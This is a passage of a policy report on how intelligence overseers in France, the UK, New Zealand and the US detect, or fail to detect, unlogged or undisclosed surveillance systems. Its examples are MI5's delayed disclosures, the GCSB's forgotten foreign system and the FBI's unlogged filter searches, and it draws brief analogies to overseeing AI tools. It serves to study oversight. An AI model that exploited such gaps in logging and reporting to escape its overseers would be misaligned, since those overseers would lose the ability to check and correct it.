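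A low number of alerts doesn't prove that the alerts are good, though. To judge their quality, the commission needs to know what the service found out about the people it identified, but the service itself supplies the analysis of relevance in the renewal request.

The second approval is also central to the argument over whether the technique is mass surveillance. The commission said in its 2024 report, quoted by the Sénat, that the law allows neither mass surveillance nor an automatic process, because the services can't use an algorithm to follow the activities of large numbers of identifiable people. Opponents reply, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that the technique automates the mass collection of metadata. Both descriptions are largely accurate, since the computer analyses data about a great many people but officers see the names of very few.

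### Web addresses and the 2025 ruling

Parliament has changed the purposes and the permitted data several times.

| Date | Permitted purposes | Full web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Terrorism, as an experiment | Not allowed |
| July 2021 | Terrorism, permanently | Allowed |
| July 2024 | National defence and foreign interference added until July 2028 | Allowed |
| June 2025 | Constitutional Council blocks the addition of organised crime | Struck down |
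| August 2026 | Organised crime added; all purposes except terrorism end in July 2029 | Allowed in three categories |

The services had asked for web addresses by 2020. They argued that their results were limited partly because people increasingly communicated over the internet, where ordinary connection data was less informative. But a web address can reveal what someone is reading as well as which site they visited, and the address of a search results page may contain the words they typed. The commission and France's data protection authority had both pointed out by January 2016 that web addresses mix metadata and content, more than five years before Parliament allowed the algorithms to use them.

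The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, had ruled on the technique in 2015 but not on the 2021 changes. It reviewed those changes only because members of parliament challenged a drug trafficking law that extended the algorithms to organised crime. On 12 June 2025 it struck down both the extension and the existing permission to use web addresses. It did so because the law allowed large-scale automated analysis of data that could reveal the content of communications, without setting conditions on what kind of information the addresses could contain.

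The permission had been in force for almost four years. According to the official commentary on the ruling, which Jourda quotes, Parliament must define the permitted data itself and can't rely solely on the commission's supervision. Better inspections would therefore not have solved the problem. The commission could object to a particular algorithm, but removing the general permission required a public challenge to the law.

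Parliament restored the use of web addresses 14 months later, with limits. An algorithm may use three kinds of address, and only if they are "strictly necessary". The first kind leads to material related to a threat, such as a terrorist group's website. There must be serious reasons to think people use the second kind as part of a threat, as with searches containing revealing keywords. The third kind has technical features that could reveal a threat, such as the signature of a known cyberattack method.

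Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues considered the category based on technical features particularly broad and tried to delete it in *Amendement N°CL21*, but the National Assembly's law committee rejected the amendment. The category has an obvious use against hackers, who often leave recognisable traces in the addresses they use. But the law doesn't specify which features count, so the commission will largely have to set the limits when it reviews each algorithm. The Constitutional Council had criticised a similar reliance on the commission.

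Jourda thinks the new categories meet the Council's requirements. The Council ruled on the 2026 law ten days before it was promulgated, but that alone doesn't settle the question, because the Council doesn't necessarily examine every article of a law it reviews.

The extension to organised crime covers trafficking in drugs, weapons and explosives, along with related money laundering and handling of the proceeds. It ends on 1 July 2029 unless Parliament renews it. The permission to use web addresses against terrorism has no end date.

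### Eight algorithms since 2017

Parliament's intelligence delegation, made up of four senators and four deputies with access to secret information, looked at the algorithms in early 2026. It reported that eight had entered service since 2017 and that six were still running (Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, 2026). Six of the eight started between 2017 and 2024 and two in 2025, and more were due in 2026. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), an article on a government report to the chairs of parliamentary committees, also puts the number in service at six.

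The delegation saw the value of the technique but called its results uneven, as some algorithms had not produced what the services hoped for. It thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions because the algorithms take time to calibrate and Parliament kept changing the rules. That caution is reasonable for the two algorithms that started in 2025, but less so for those that have been running for years.

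The delegation didn't say how many alerts the algorithms had produced, how many were false or how many threats they had uncovered. Totals for all six algorithms would reveal little about how any one of them works. Without such figures, outsiders can't check the delegation's assessment that the technique is useful. Jourda's report doesn't independently confirm that assessment, because it relies on it and she chairs the delegation.

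The commission helps shape each algorithm for months before the formal request, so a service has time to fix or drop whatever the commission dislikes. The number of algorithms it has refused would therefore be a poor measure of how strict it is, and the changes it obtains during design would be a better one. Early involvement probably produces better algorithms, but it also means that the commission eventually reviews a design it helped to produce.

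Parliament will receive another report by January 2029, six months before the newer purposes expire. *Amendement N° CL25* (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026) secured a more detailed version for the intelligence delegation. It required examples of how the services use the algorithms, and the final law goes further, requiring that version to present the algorithms themselves.

### What the commission says about its capacity

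The commission's president told the Senate that the commission already considered itself at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. Jourda accepts that the commission's new powers will depend on its resources.

Algorithms are a small part of the commission's caseload. Six algorithms need about 18 renewals a year, whereas in 2024 the commission gave 14,316 opinions on phone tapping and 5,715 on hacking into computers and phones. The hacking figure had more than doubled since 2020. But reviewing an algorithm takes much more technical work than reviewing an ordinary phone tap. The law that gave the commission more data to inspect also gave the services new reasons to request algorithms.

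The commission is better placed to check algorithms than some other techniques because the GIC, rather than the services, holds the data. The commission had to ask for a similar arrangement for hacking. The project to bring the data together at the GIC was on schedule in July, according to Intelligence Online's *Le gendarme des interceptions marque à la culotte le "hacking" des services* (2026). Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reported in June that the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, provides tools for the commission's checks on the surveillance of international communications. An overseer may find it hard to tell whether tools supplied by the agency it inspects show everything.

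The 2026 law also makes it harder for the public to hear from insiders. Intelligence officers must now submit any work about their service's activities to the minister before publishing it, a duty that continues for ten years after they leave. The minister can block a work that would reveal secrets, or technical capabilities whose disclosure would make the service less effective. An officer who ignores the rule risks a year in prison. The rule covers only material intended for publication, so it doesn't prevent an officer from taking concerns about an algorithm to the commission.

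## Systems that overseers were not told about at MI5 and New Zealand's GCSB

The French commission can inspect an algorithm directly because a separate office runs the algorithm. Overseers in Britain and New Zealand rely more on what the agencies tell them. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, broke the rules on deleting intercepted material for more than four years before it told its commissioner in 2019. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), hosted a foreign partner's system for about seven years without telling its minister or its watchdog.

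MI5's system was a computing environment where staff stored and analysed data, and the GCSB's picked out signals and sent them abroad. Neither was AI in the usual sense, but an overseer of a secret AI model would depend on the same kinds of lists, logs and reports that failed in these two cases.

### The commissioner, the judges and the Tribunal

The UK's public register leaves out MI5, so the main outside check on how MI5 handles data is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge, holds the post and leads its office, IPCO. IPCO's inspectors examine how more than 600 public bodies use covert powers such as interception, hacking and informants.

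Judicial commissioners work alongside the inspectors and approve warrants. Before MI5 can tap a phone, the Home Secretary must be satisfied that the tap is justified and that MI5 will protect the recordings and delete them when it no longer needs them. Since 2018, a judicial commissioner has normally had to approve the Home Secretary's decision too, an arrangement known as the double lock. As in Canada and the Netherlands, a new model for analysing data that the agency already holds would not normally need this approval.

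The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a separate court that hears claims against the intelligence agencies, partly in secret. It can quash warrants and order agencies to destroy data.

Agencies must also report their own errors. Under a 2018 code of practice, they must tell the commissioner about a serious breach of the interception safeguards within ten working days of their internal processes establishing that it occurred. Agencies should confirm suspected errors quickly under the code, but an agency that investigates slowly can delay the deadline.

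### Data in "ungoverned spaces"

The fullest public account of MI5's data store is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a judgment in a case brought by two civil liberties groups. The judges call the store "the technology environment". By law, MI5 had to make as few copies of intercepted material as possible and destroy each copy once there were no grounds for keeping it. In January 2016, staff found that the store might hold data in "ungoverned spaces", outside MI5's own policies. An undated internal paper compared much of the store to the "wild west".

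Earlier overseers had nearly found the problem. After Edward Snowden leaked American intelligence files in 2013, Sir Anthony May, then the Interception Commissioner, asked the agencies how they stored and deleted intercepted material. His office found that MI5 kept some of it for too long and did not always delete it properly. But he thought it impractical to demand major changes while MI5 was starting a long programme to reform its information systems.

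On 18 November 2014, an internal minute recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Eight days later, another commissioner, Sir Paul Kennedy, inspected MI5 and concluded that its compliance was good. The Tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the commissioners properly, because MI5 did not yet know of serious deletion failures across its systems. The Tribunal found that the serious failings in the store began in late 2014.

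### What MI5 knew and what it reported

MI5 accepts that by late 2015 it knew of possible failures, and that by May 2016 it knew of a "very high risk" that it was breaking the law. It also accepts that it should have told the commissioner that year. Internal papers quoted in the judgment show how far MI5's reports to outsiders differed from what its staff were writing.

| When | Inside MI5 | What MI5 told outsiders |
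|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Staff write that MI5 cannot assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | Home Office: there is a "red" compliance risk, and MI5 has a plan to reduce it |
| April–July 2018 | Staff write that MI5 cannot report confidently on its legal compliance | Home Office: MI5 will be ready to comply fully with the new surveillance law |
| October 2018 | Board members learn that systems are not handling data as the law requires | Home Office: the risk is now "amber", so MI5 need not brief the commissioner |
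| November 2018 | The board has been warned that the commissioner might refuse warrants | Home Office: MI5 sees no need to brief the Home Secretary |
| January 2019 | A board committee decides on 24 January to tell the commissioner | Commissioner, 31 January: work to implement the new law "has gone well so far" |

In December 2018 an MI5 policy director advised the board to report the problem as soon as possible, warning that the commissioner or the Tribunal would see a delay as a serious breach of trust. On 21 February 2019 MI5 gave notice of a briefing, and it briefed the commissioner six days later.

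The detection lag was therefore about four years and three months. MI5 took roughly the first 18 months to recognise how serious the risk was. For almost three years after that, it knew enough to report the problem but didn't.

MI5 told the commissioner that it "did not sufficiently understand the issues" until board discussions in late 2018. Sir Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, thought the board had a clear view of the problems by January 2018, and called the failure to properly disclose them inexcusable. The Tribunal had no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information, but it called the board's silence "a serious misjudgement".

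The Home Office could have asked more questions. It had known of a red compliance risk since December 2016, but the official overseeing MI5 took "risk" to mean that MI5 might break the law in future, not that it was already doing so. The Tribunal compared this to a Canadian case in which intelligence officers classed plainly illegal activity as a "high legal risk", which let managers weigh it against the benefits and accept it. The same could happen with AI, since many AI policies also have agencies rate their systems by risk.

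### The inspection and the threat to stop warrants

IPCO's inspectors arrived on 18 March 2019, less than three weeks after the briefing. On 5 April, Fulford ruled that MI5 had held and handled data in "an undoubted unlawful manner". Ministers and judges had approved warrants without knowing how MI5 was really handling the data. Fulford effectively put MI5 into special measures, which meant that judicial commissioners would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 could show that it would handle the material lawfully.

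In May, MI5 disclosed possible problems in a second environment and admitted it had known of some risks there since 2016. The inspectors returned in April, June and September. By October, Fulford was confident that MI5 met the required standards, and he praised the speed of its response. Deleting old data from the store was still at an early stage.

The commissioner got results within months, while the European Data Protection Supervisor spent years trying to make Europol sort or delete its data. The main difference is probably that MI5 can't do much of its work without warrants. But the commissioner's power to refuse warrants may also have discouraged MI5 from reporting the problem, since its board knew in October 2018 that he might refuse new ones if he found out.

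### The Tribunal's ruling

In January 2023 the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 and that warrants issued between then and 5 April 2019 were unlawful because the required safeguards were not in place. MI5 had a duty to tell ministers about serious, longstanding breaches when it asked for warrants. According to the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament, published by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers also acted unlawfully from December 2016 by approving warrants without making adequate inquiries.

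The Tribunal also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour in an earlier case by failing to disclose how it had used bulk communications data. A separate secret judgment deals with whether MI5 also broke the rules on copying, access and confidential legal material.

The claimants wanted the Tribunal to quash the unlawful warrants and order MI5 to destroy the data. The Tribunal refused to do either because doing so would have badly damaged national security. MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small part of it for too long, and there was no evidence that any individual had been harmed. The judges described their published findings as "part of the remedy".

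The two groups also argued that the oversight system was ineffective because it depended on MI5 reporting its own failures. The Tribunal disagreed, pointing to the commissioner's vigorous action in 2019 once he knew about the problem. That answers only part of the objection, because the commissioner hadn't found the problem himself, and two earlier commissioners had examined MI5's deletion of data without uncovering the problem's full extent. The Tribunal blamed the delay on MI5's failure to follow its legal duties rather than on the system, but independent oversight is most needed when an agency doesn't follow its duties.

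### False evidence about an agent

In a more recent case, IPCO's inspectors reached the right conclusion about MI5's conduct, but MI5 persuaded them to abandon it. The case involved an informant known as X, a violent neo-Nazi who abused his girlfriend, "Beth". In 2020, an MI5 officer tried to stop a BBC story about X by telling the reporter that X was an agent. This broke MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but MI5 later told the courts that it had kept to the policy. Because X's status was officially secret, Beth could not see key evidence for her claim against MI5.

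MI5 gives inspectors a complete list of the agents authorised in the period under review, from which they choose cases to examine. They had never reviewed X's case before MI5 wrote to them in January 2022 about the BBC's interest. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* (2025) reports that inspectors examined the case in August 2022 and concluded that MI5 had revealed X's status to the BBC. MI5 denied this when it saw their draft report. Leveson asked for records from the time, but MI5 had none and sent copies of its evidence to the High Court instead. That evidence was also false, but IPCO accepted it and removed the finding.

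The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that IPCO also wrongly claimed in the final version, from March 2024, that the reporter's witness statement supported MI5. IPCO accepted that this was its own interpretation of the statement. But it had kept its criticism of MI5's poor records, which it considered more important than whether MI5 had revealed X's status.

The BBC exposed the false evidence. According to its article *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*, it had notes and recordings of the reporter's calls with MI5 and challenged MI5 in late 2024. In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled the court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the commissioner and the security-cleared barristers in the case. The judges wrote that each of these safeguards depends on "high standards of candour" from the agencies, in a passage quoted in the Tribunal's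 *Beth v Security Service* (2025).

MI5's internal review blamed mistakes, poor memories and bad record-keeping. Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, later investigated and reached harsher conclusions. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his finding that the officer who spoke to the reporter knew throughout what he had done and did not report it. Others at MI5 knew as well. Goldring also found that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies", according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's account of the report, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026). MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, apologised and began a programme of changes. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026).

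The Tribunal has called for unannounced inspections in future cases to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025). These could help inspectors find records that an agency has not mentioned, but in this case the inspectors had already seen enough to reach the right conclusion. They could have kept that conclusion in the report and printed MI5's denial beside it, much as Canada's former review committee published its disagreement with CSIS.

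### The parliamentary committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers with access to secret material, oversees the agencies on Parliament's behalf. It says no other committee can effectively scrutinise the agencies or the parts of ordinary departments that work on intelligence and security. But the Cabinet Office, which the committee partly oversees, controls the committee's staff and budget.

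In May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained that safeguards meant to protect its staff from this influence had been "comprehensively dismantled". It wanted to move its office out of the Cabinet Office and hire more people. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) reports that its office had the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and a budget of £1.84 million. Neither figure had risen since 2013, although the agencies had grown considerably.

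Ministers accept that the committee's independence matters. In an April 2026 parliamentary answer, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, Jarvis (2026) indicated that the Cabinet Office had agreed to at least some of what the committee wanted. More staff would let the committee look into more subjects, but the MI5 cases suggest it would also need ways to check what the agencies tell it.

### A foreign system inside the GCSB

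New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, investigated a system that the GCSB had hosted for a foreign agency he did not name. *Inquiry into GCSB's hosting of a foreign capability* (Horsley, 2024) describes the system only in part because the details are highly classified. The foreign agency supplied and controlled hardware in a GCSB facility. The hardware selected some of the signals the GCSB had collected and sent them to the foreign agency, which combined them with other information to help find distant targets. The results could support military action.

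GCSB staff saw the risks from the start. They consulted another foreign agency that hosted the same system and noted that the GCSB would need a procedure for checking each use. In late 2011, Simon Murdoch, the GCSB's acting head, wrote that the minister might have to know about the plan or approve it, and that the GCSB might have to consult the Inspector-General.

Murdoch left the week before Christmas, and his successor, Ian Fletcher, started in February 2012. A deputy director signed the agreement in March. Fletcher told the inquiry that he did not recall being briefed on the system. Horsley found no record that anyone had told the minister or the Inspector-General, and no explanation for the omission. The change of leadership seems a likely reason, and Horsley warned that such transitions remain a weak point.

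### How the GCSB lost sight of it

The agreement promised New Zealand "full knowledge and concurrence" of what the partner did with the system. In practice, the partner was to email the GCSB before each task, and the GCSB would reply only if it objected.

The system began work in early 2013. Horsley found at least 45 tasks but a recorded purpose for only one. GCSB staff sometimes learned of the partner's use of the system only because it was sending unusually large amounts of data. Some had to ask the partner for a copy of the agreement their own agency had signed. One wrote that the process "should be totally invisible to us". The GCSB never audited the system and never held the review due within two years.

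This part of the case applies most directly to AI. An agency that runs a model for an ally or a supplier could end up with engineers who maintain it without knowing its purpose, and managers who don't know it exists.

The GCSB's leaders rediscovered the system in 2020, after staff raised concerns about a different partner system. An equipment failure stopped the rediscovered system that year, and the GCSB did not restart it. The GCSB told the Inspector-General about the system in late 2020, nearly eight years after it began operating. In its response to the inquiry, the GCSB (2024) points out that it reported the matter itself and accepts that it failed to inform the minister and managed the system poorly.

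The GCSB's lag arose because its senior managers and lawyers had forgotten about the system, whereas MI5's board knew about its problem and delayed reporting it. An overseer would not have found the GCSB system by reading warrant applications, because none of them mentioned it. The GCSB explained that the staff responsible for the 2020 application hadn't known about the system. Inspecting the facility's hardware or interviewing the engineers might have revealed it years earlier.

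### Lawful but improper

The GCSB argued that its ministerial authorisations and warrants were broad enough to cover the system. Horsley largely agreed, finding that hosting it was lawful because in 2012 the minister had authorised the GCSB to share intelligence with a long list of foreign agencies, without conditions. But Horsley called it "improper" to keep such a significant decision from the minister, who was supposed to control the agency. He also found that the GCSB had not fully complied with a later condition on human rights, because it had no process for considering what each task was for.

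Horsley could not establish whether the data had supported military action. The GCSB's collection covered a limited geographical area, which made this less likely, but the records were too poor to rule it out. If the GCSB had collected new signals at the partner's request for a military operation, that would have been unlawful. Horsley had no access to the partner's systems and could not discuss them with the partner. The GCSB had also been unable to get task records more than two years old from its partners because of a "system upgrade". The public learned of the case in March 2024, more than three years after the Inspector-General did.

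Horsley recommended that the GCSB compile a register of all foreign-run collection and analysis systems in New Zealand, audit its own systems and show his office new international agreements. The GCSB accepted all his recommendations and had finished the audit by September 2024, according to RNZ's *GCSB completes audit of systems, including capabilities of foreign partners* (2024). Both of New Zealand's intelligence agencies had been required to keep a central register of their international arrangements since 2021.

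Horsley thought his office would have seen the 2012 agreement if it had been entered in such a register. That is probably right for new agreements, since somebody has to register them when they are signed. But a register compiled from staff memory in 2019 would have missed the system because the people in charge no longer knew they had it, so the audit is at least as important as the register.

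## The FBI search tool that escaped the count

FBI agents used this search tool openly, whereas New Zealand's GCSB forgot that it was hosting a foreign system. But the FBI didn't recognise that its agents were searching for Americans' data, so it left those searches out of the log that its overseers rely on. The Justice Department noticed in August 2024, four months after Congress had ordered an audit of every such search. The tool was a database filter, not AI, but searches made with AI tools could be left out of a log in the same way.

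### What counts as a search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise the collection for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data.

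Suppose the NSA targets a shipping broker in Lisbon who exchanges emails with an accountant in Chicago. The government is not allowed to target the accountant, but it collects and stores her emails to the broker. An FBI agent who later searches the database for her email address is making a "US person query", a search for an American's data. Critics call this a backdoor search, because the agent can read her emails without the court order needed to wiretap her directly.

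An agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and avoid retrieving more than necessary. The FBI gets only part of the data, covering about 3.7% of targets in 2024. But 1,500 to 2,500 of its staff searched that part in the year from April 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

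### Five reviewers and one log

| Reviewer | What it does | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | Audits every search that agents label as being for an American | The FBI's log |
| National Security Division (NSD) of the Justice Department | Does the same, and reports breaches to the court and Congress | The log, plus visits to FBI offices |
| Justice Department inspector general | Carries out studies that Congress orders, published in 2012 and 2025 | NSD's findings, documents and interviews |
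| Surveillance court | Reviews the rules every year and can find them unlawful | NSD's reports and briefs from outside lawyers |
| Congress | Decides whether to renew the law | Reports from all of the above |

The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) does most of the oversight. It starts checking each week's searches the following week, and it is independent of the FBI, though both belong to the Justice Department. The FBI's own audit office is much weaker. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three full-time employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts.

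Nearly all of these reviewers start from the same log, so a search missing from it is likely to escape them all. If five reviewers instead worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a bad search, only about 3% of bad searches would escape all five.

### Violations and reforms from 2016 to 2024

NSD's audits found little wrong in the first years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. From about 2016, they found a growing number of searches that broke the rules, many by agents who misunderstood those rules. Some agents ran long lists of names as a single "batch job" with one justification for the whole list.

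In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Among other things, the court criticized the FBI for not making agents write down why they were searching for an American, which NSA and CIA staff had to do. The FBI began requiring a written reason in 2019, but let agents choose it from a drop-down menu.

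NSD reported further improper searches in 2020 and 2021, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the Capitol attack, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some agents did not know they were searching Section 702 data, because the FBI's databases included it unless agents opted out.

The FBI reversed that default in the summer of 2021 and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. It later replaced the menu with a free-text explanation, and in 2023 introduced escalating penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules. The official yearly counts fell sharply.

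| Year (December to November) | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One hacking investigation caused most of the rise |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers had to approve every batch job from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required approval for almost every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

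These figures count a search term once even if agents used it several times. The largest fall followed the new default and the approval rule for batch jobs, so changing the software settings may have reduced the count more than years of guidance did.

Congress turned many of these reforms into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American beforehand, unless there is a threat to life, and bans most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. For two years, the Justice Department had to audit every search that the FBI identified as being for an American, and to do so within 180 days of the search.

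### The participants filter

The FBI's main database for Section 702 data had an "advanced filter function". An agent could choose a case file, or a target's phone number or email address, and get a list of the "participants" who had been in contact with the target. The agent could then select a name to see that person's communications. In the example, the agent would open the Lisbon broker's emails and click on the Chicago accountant's address instead of typing it.

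The FBI did not treat that click as a search. NSD decided it was one because the database used the accountant's address as a search term to retrieve raw data. Nobody had built the filter with searches in mind, so it did not prompt the agent for a reason or a lawyer's approval, or record the click as a search.

NSD learned of the filter in about August 2024 and promptly told the surveillance court. NSD then studied the filter for roughly six months, while agents could keep using it. It reported its conclusion to the court in February 2025 and had the FBI switch the filter off early that year. Suspending the filter in August would have been safer, and agents could still have typed the same searches with the usual approvals.

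The FBI rebuilt the filter so that it logs each selection as a search and shows the agent the standard prompts. The FBI switched it back on later in 2025, after NSD judged that the new version followed the rules.

No public account gives the date when agents first used the filter, so the time NSD took to notice it is unknown. NSD's lawyers have no access to the database, but they sometimes watch agents use it during field office visits and training sessions, and have periodically spotted functions that break the rules. This method is effective because the lawyers look at the software instead of the log, but it depends on an agent using the right function while a lawyer is in the room. France's intelligence commission, by contrast, has direct access to the algorithms it reviews.

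NSD thought that most of the unrecorded searches probably had a proper purpose. The filter only narrowed results that an agent had already retrieved, so if the original search was justified, the narrower one usually would be too. This is plausible, because contact with a lawful target had been one of the standard reasons in the FBI's old drop-down menu. NSD also found nothing to show that agents had used the filter on politicians or journalists, or solely to find evidence of crimes. But it had no historical records to check, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), so its failure to find such searches is only weak evidence that there were none.

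A chatbot connected to the same database could repeat the problem. If an agent asked it who the broker had discussed payments with, it might retrieve the accountant's emails without the agent typing her name. Unless the software logged its own lookups, the record would contain only one question about a foreigner. An AI register probably wouldn't help, because it lists whole systems, and the overseers already knew this database existed.

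### What the inspector general found

The 2024 law required the inspector general to assess how well the FBI was following the rules. The report, published in October 2025, was encouraging. NSD had audited 9,089 searches for Americans in the year after the law passed and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%.

Most of the errors were minor. Sixty-eight searches failed the legal test for searching at all, and 37 of those failed only because of typing mistakes. An agent who misspells a suspect's name has no factual basis to search for the person whose name was typed. In just 18 cases, agents had too few facts to justify the search. Another 49 searches lacked a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them from the first two months of the new rule.

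The inspector general's office did not check any searches itself and relied on NSD's legal judgements. That is reasonable, since NSD has the expertise and had caught the FBI many times before.

The report discusses the filter only in about two pages near the end. The executive summary mentions only "technological issues" with the FBI's main database, and none of the four recommendations concerns the filter. The inspector general could not have included the filter searches in the compliance rate, because nobody knew how many there were. But he could have added a sentence beside the rate in the summary to disclose that it left out an entire category of searches.

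The inspector general warned that the figures were approximate, partly because agents sometimes label a search for an American as a search for a foreigner. These mislabelled searches are also left out of the audit of searches for Americans. NSD checked for such errors in 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners at 18 field offices and one headquarters division. It found that 64, or 0.6%, were for Americans. That is a low rate, but outsiders can't work out how many searches were mislabelled overall without knowing the total number of searches for foreigners.

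One office can also do much worse than the average. According to the surveillance court's 2025 summary, the Justice Department's National Security Division visited 17 FBI divisions and found that 0.9% of the searches it reviewed failed the legal test. In one division, 46 of 396 (11.6%) failed.

### What 98.9% leaves out

The government's March 2026 fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports a compliance rate of 98.9% and 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025. It specifies that the rate covers searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans and that NSD reviewed. It also states that NSD and the FBI's audit office review 100% of searches for Americans, which can only be true of the searches in the log.

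If 98.9% of the 7,413 searches complied, about 7,331 did. Suppose that another 2,000 searches went unrecorded, and that none of them complied. The 2,000 is an invented number, because the real one is unknown. The rate would then be

7,331 ÷ (7,413 + 2,000) ≈ 78%.

The assumption that none of the searches complied follows from the rules. An unrecorded search breaks them even if the agent had good reasons, and the old filter did not require agents to get approval or write down a reason.

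A more lenient measure counts only whether the agent had a proper basis for searching. In the inspector general's review, 99.3% of the audited searches passed that test. If 90% of the unrecorded searches also passed (another invented figure, chosen to reflect NSD's view that most were proper), adding the same 2,000 searches would barely change the result.

| Unrecorded searches (invented) | Followed all the rules | Had a proper basis |
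|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 500 | 93% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 27% | 93% |

The calculation is rough, since the official total counts repeated search terms once and the audits may count them every time. Still, it explains how the FBI's defenders and critics can reach such different conclusions about the same filter and could both be right. Defenders can argue that few Americans lost any privacy without good reason, while critics can argue that the safeguards Congress ordered didn't operate for a large share of searches.

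### The case that the reforms worked

The government can point to several signs that the FBI's use of the search tool has improved. Recorded searches fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. Auditors no longer find agents running thousands of names without a reason for each one, and most of the remaining errors in the inspector general's review were clerical. In April 2026, before Congress was due to vote on renewing the law, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) made a similar case. They cited extra training, penalties for breaking the rules and a requirement that outside lawyers take part in the court's annual review, though they thought the FBI's systems could still improve.

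Some FBI and NSD witnesses told the inspector general they worry that the reforms have gone too far and that agents might now miss threats because they search too little. They cited paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of "FISA jail", their name for the consequences of an improper search. None of the agents interviewed said they were reluctant to search themselves. Searches rose 35% in 2025, to 7,413, and only 28% returned data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

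*The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a reply by Brennan Center writers in Just Security, says that the true query totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, as is the compliance rate. It also asks whether other FBI systems or other agencies have similar tools that nobody has found yet.

Their criticism applies to the trend as well as the totals. In April 2024 the surveillance court called the fall in searches "striking" and thought it showed by itself that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. NSD didn't learn of the filter until four months later. Each new approval rule made typed searches more of a nuisance, which may have made the filter more attractive to agents, so some of the fall might reflect a switch from typed searches to the filter. No records exist to test this. But the filter can hardly account for a drop from almost three million searches to a few thousand,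 and most of that drop followed changes to defaults and batch jobs.

The Brennan Center wants agents to get a court order before they read Americans' communications. A federal district court has ruled that some of these warrantless searches were unconstitutional, and in 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote. The Brennan Center argues that the low official count supports requiring a court order, because the courts could easily handle a few thousand applications. It expects far fewer than that, because most searches find nothing and agents could check for results before applying.

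A warrant requirement would make the agent get an independent judge's approval before reading the accountant's emails, which no audit does. But it alone would not have solved the problem of the filter. The FBI didn't seek a lawyer's approval to use the filter because it didn't think doing so counted as a search, and it presumably would not have asked a judge either. Under any of these rules, somebody has to test what each function of the software retrieves before agents start using it.

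### Similar tools at several agencies

The surveillance court already had doubts about other software. Its March 2025 opinion discussed an NSA system that let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the NSA had selected under a different surveillance authority, without confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that NSA policy was strict enough in practice to make the searches lawful, but the court was not fully persuaded and demanded more information. The opinion also described a November 2020 coding error that stopped an FBI system from deleting some emails and chats. The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items, only some of which came from Section 702.

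On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year, but it objected to filter tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The opinion is secret, so the public knows about it through leaks, officials' summaries and a few senators. The New York Times published the first details on 9 April. It reported that the judge found that narrowing a foreign target's results to one American's communications counts as a search for that American. The agencies would therefore have to redesign their tools.

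NSD had applied essentially this reasoning to the FBI's filter a year earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the judge was concerned about filters, but did not confirm the order to redesign them. Nextgov/FCW also obtained official talking points, according to which the government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem.

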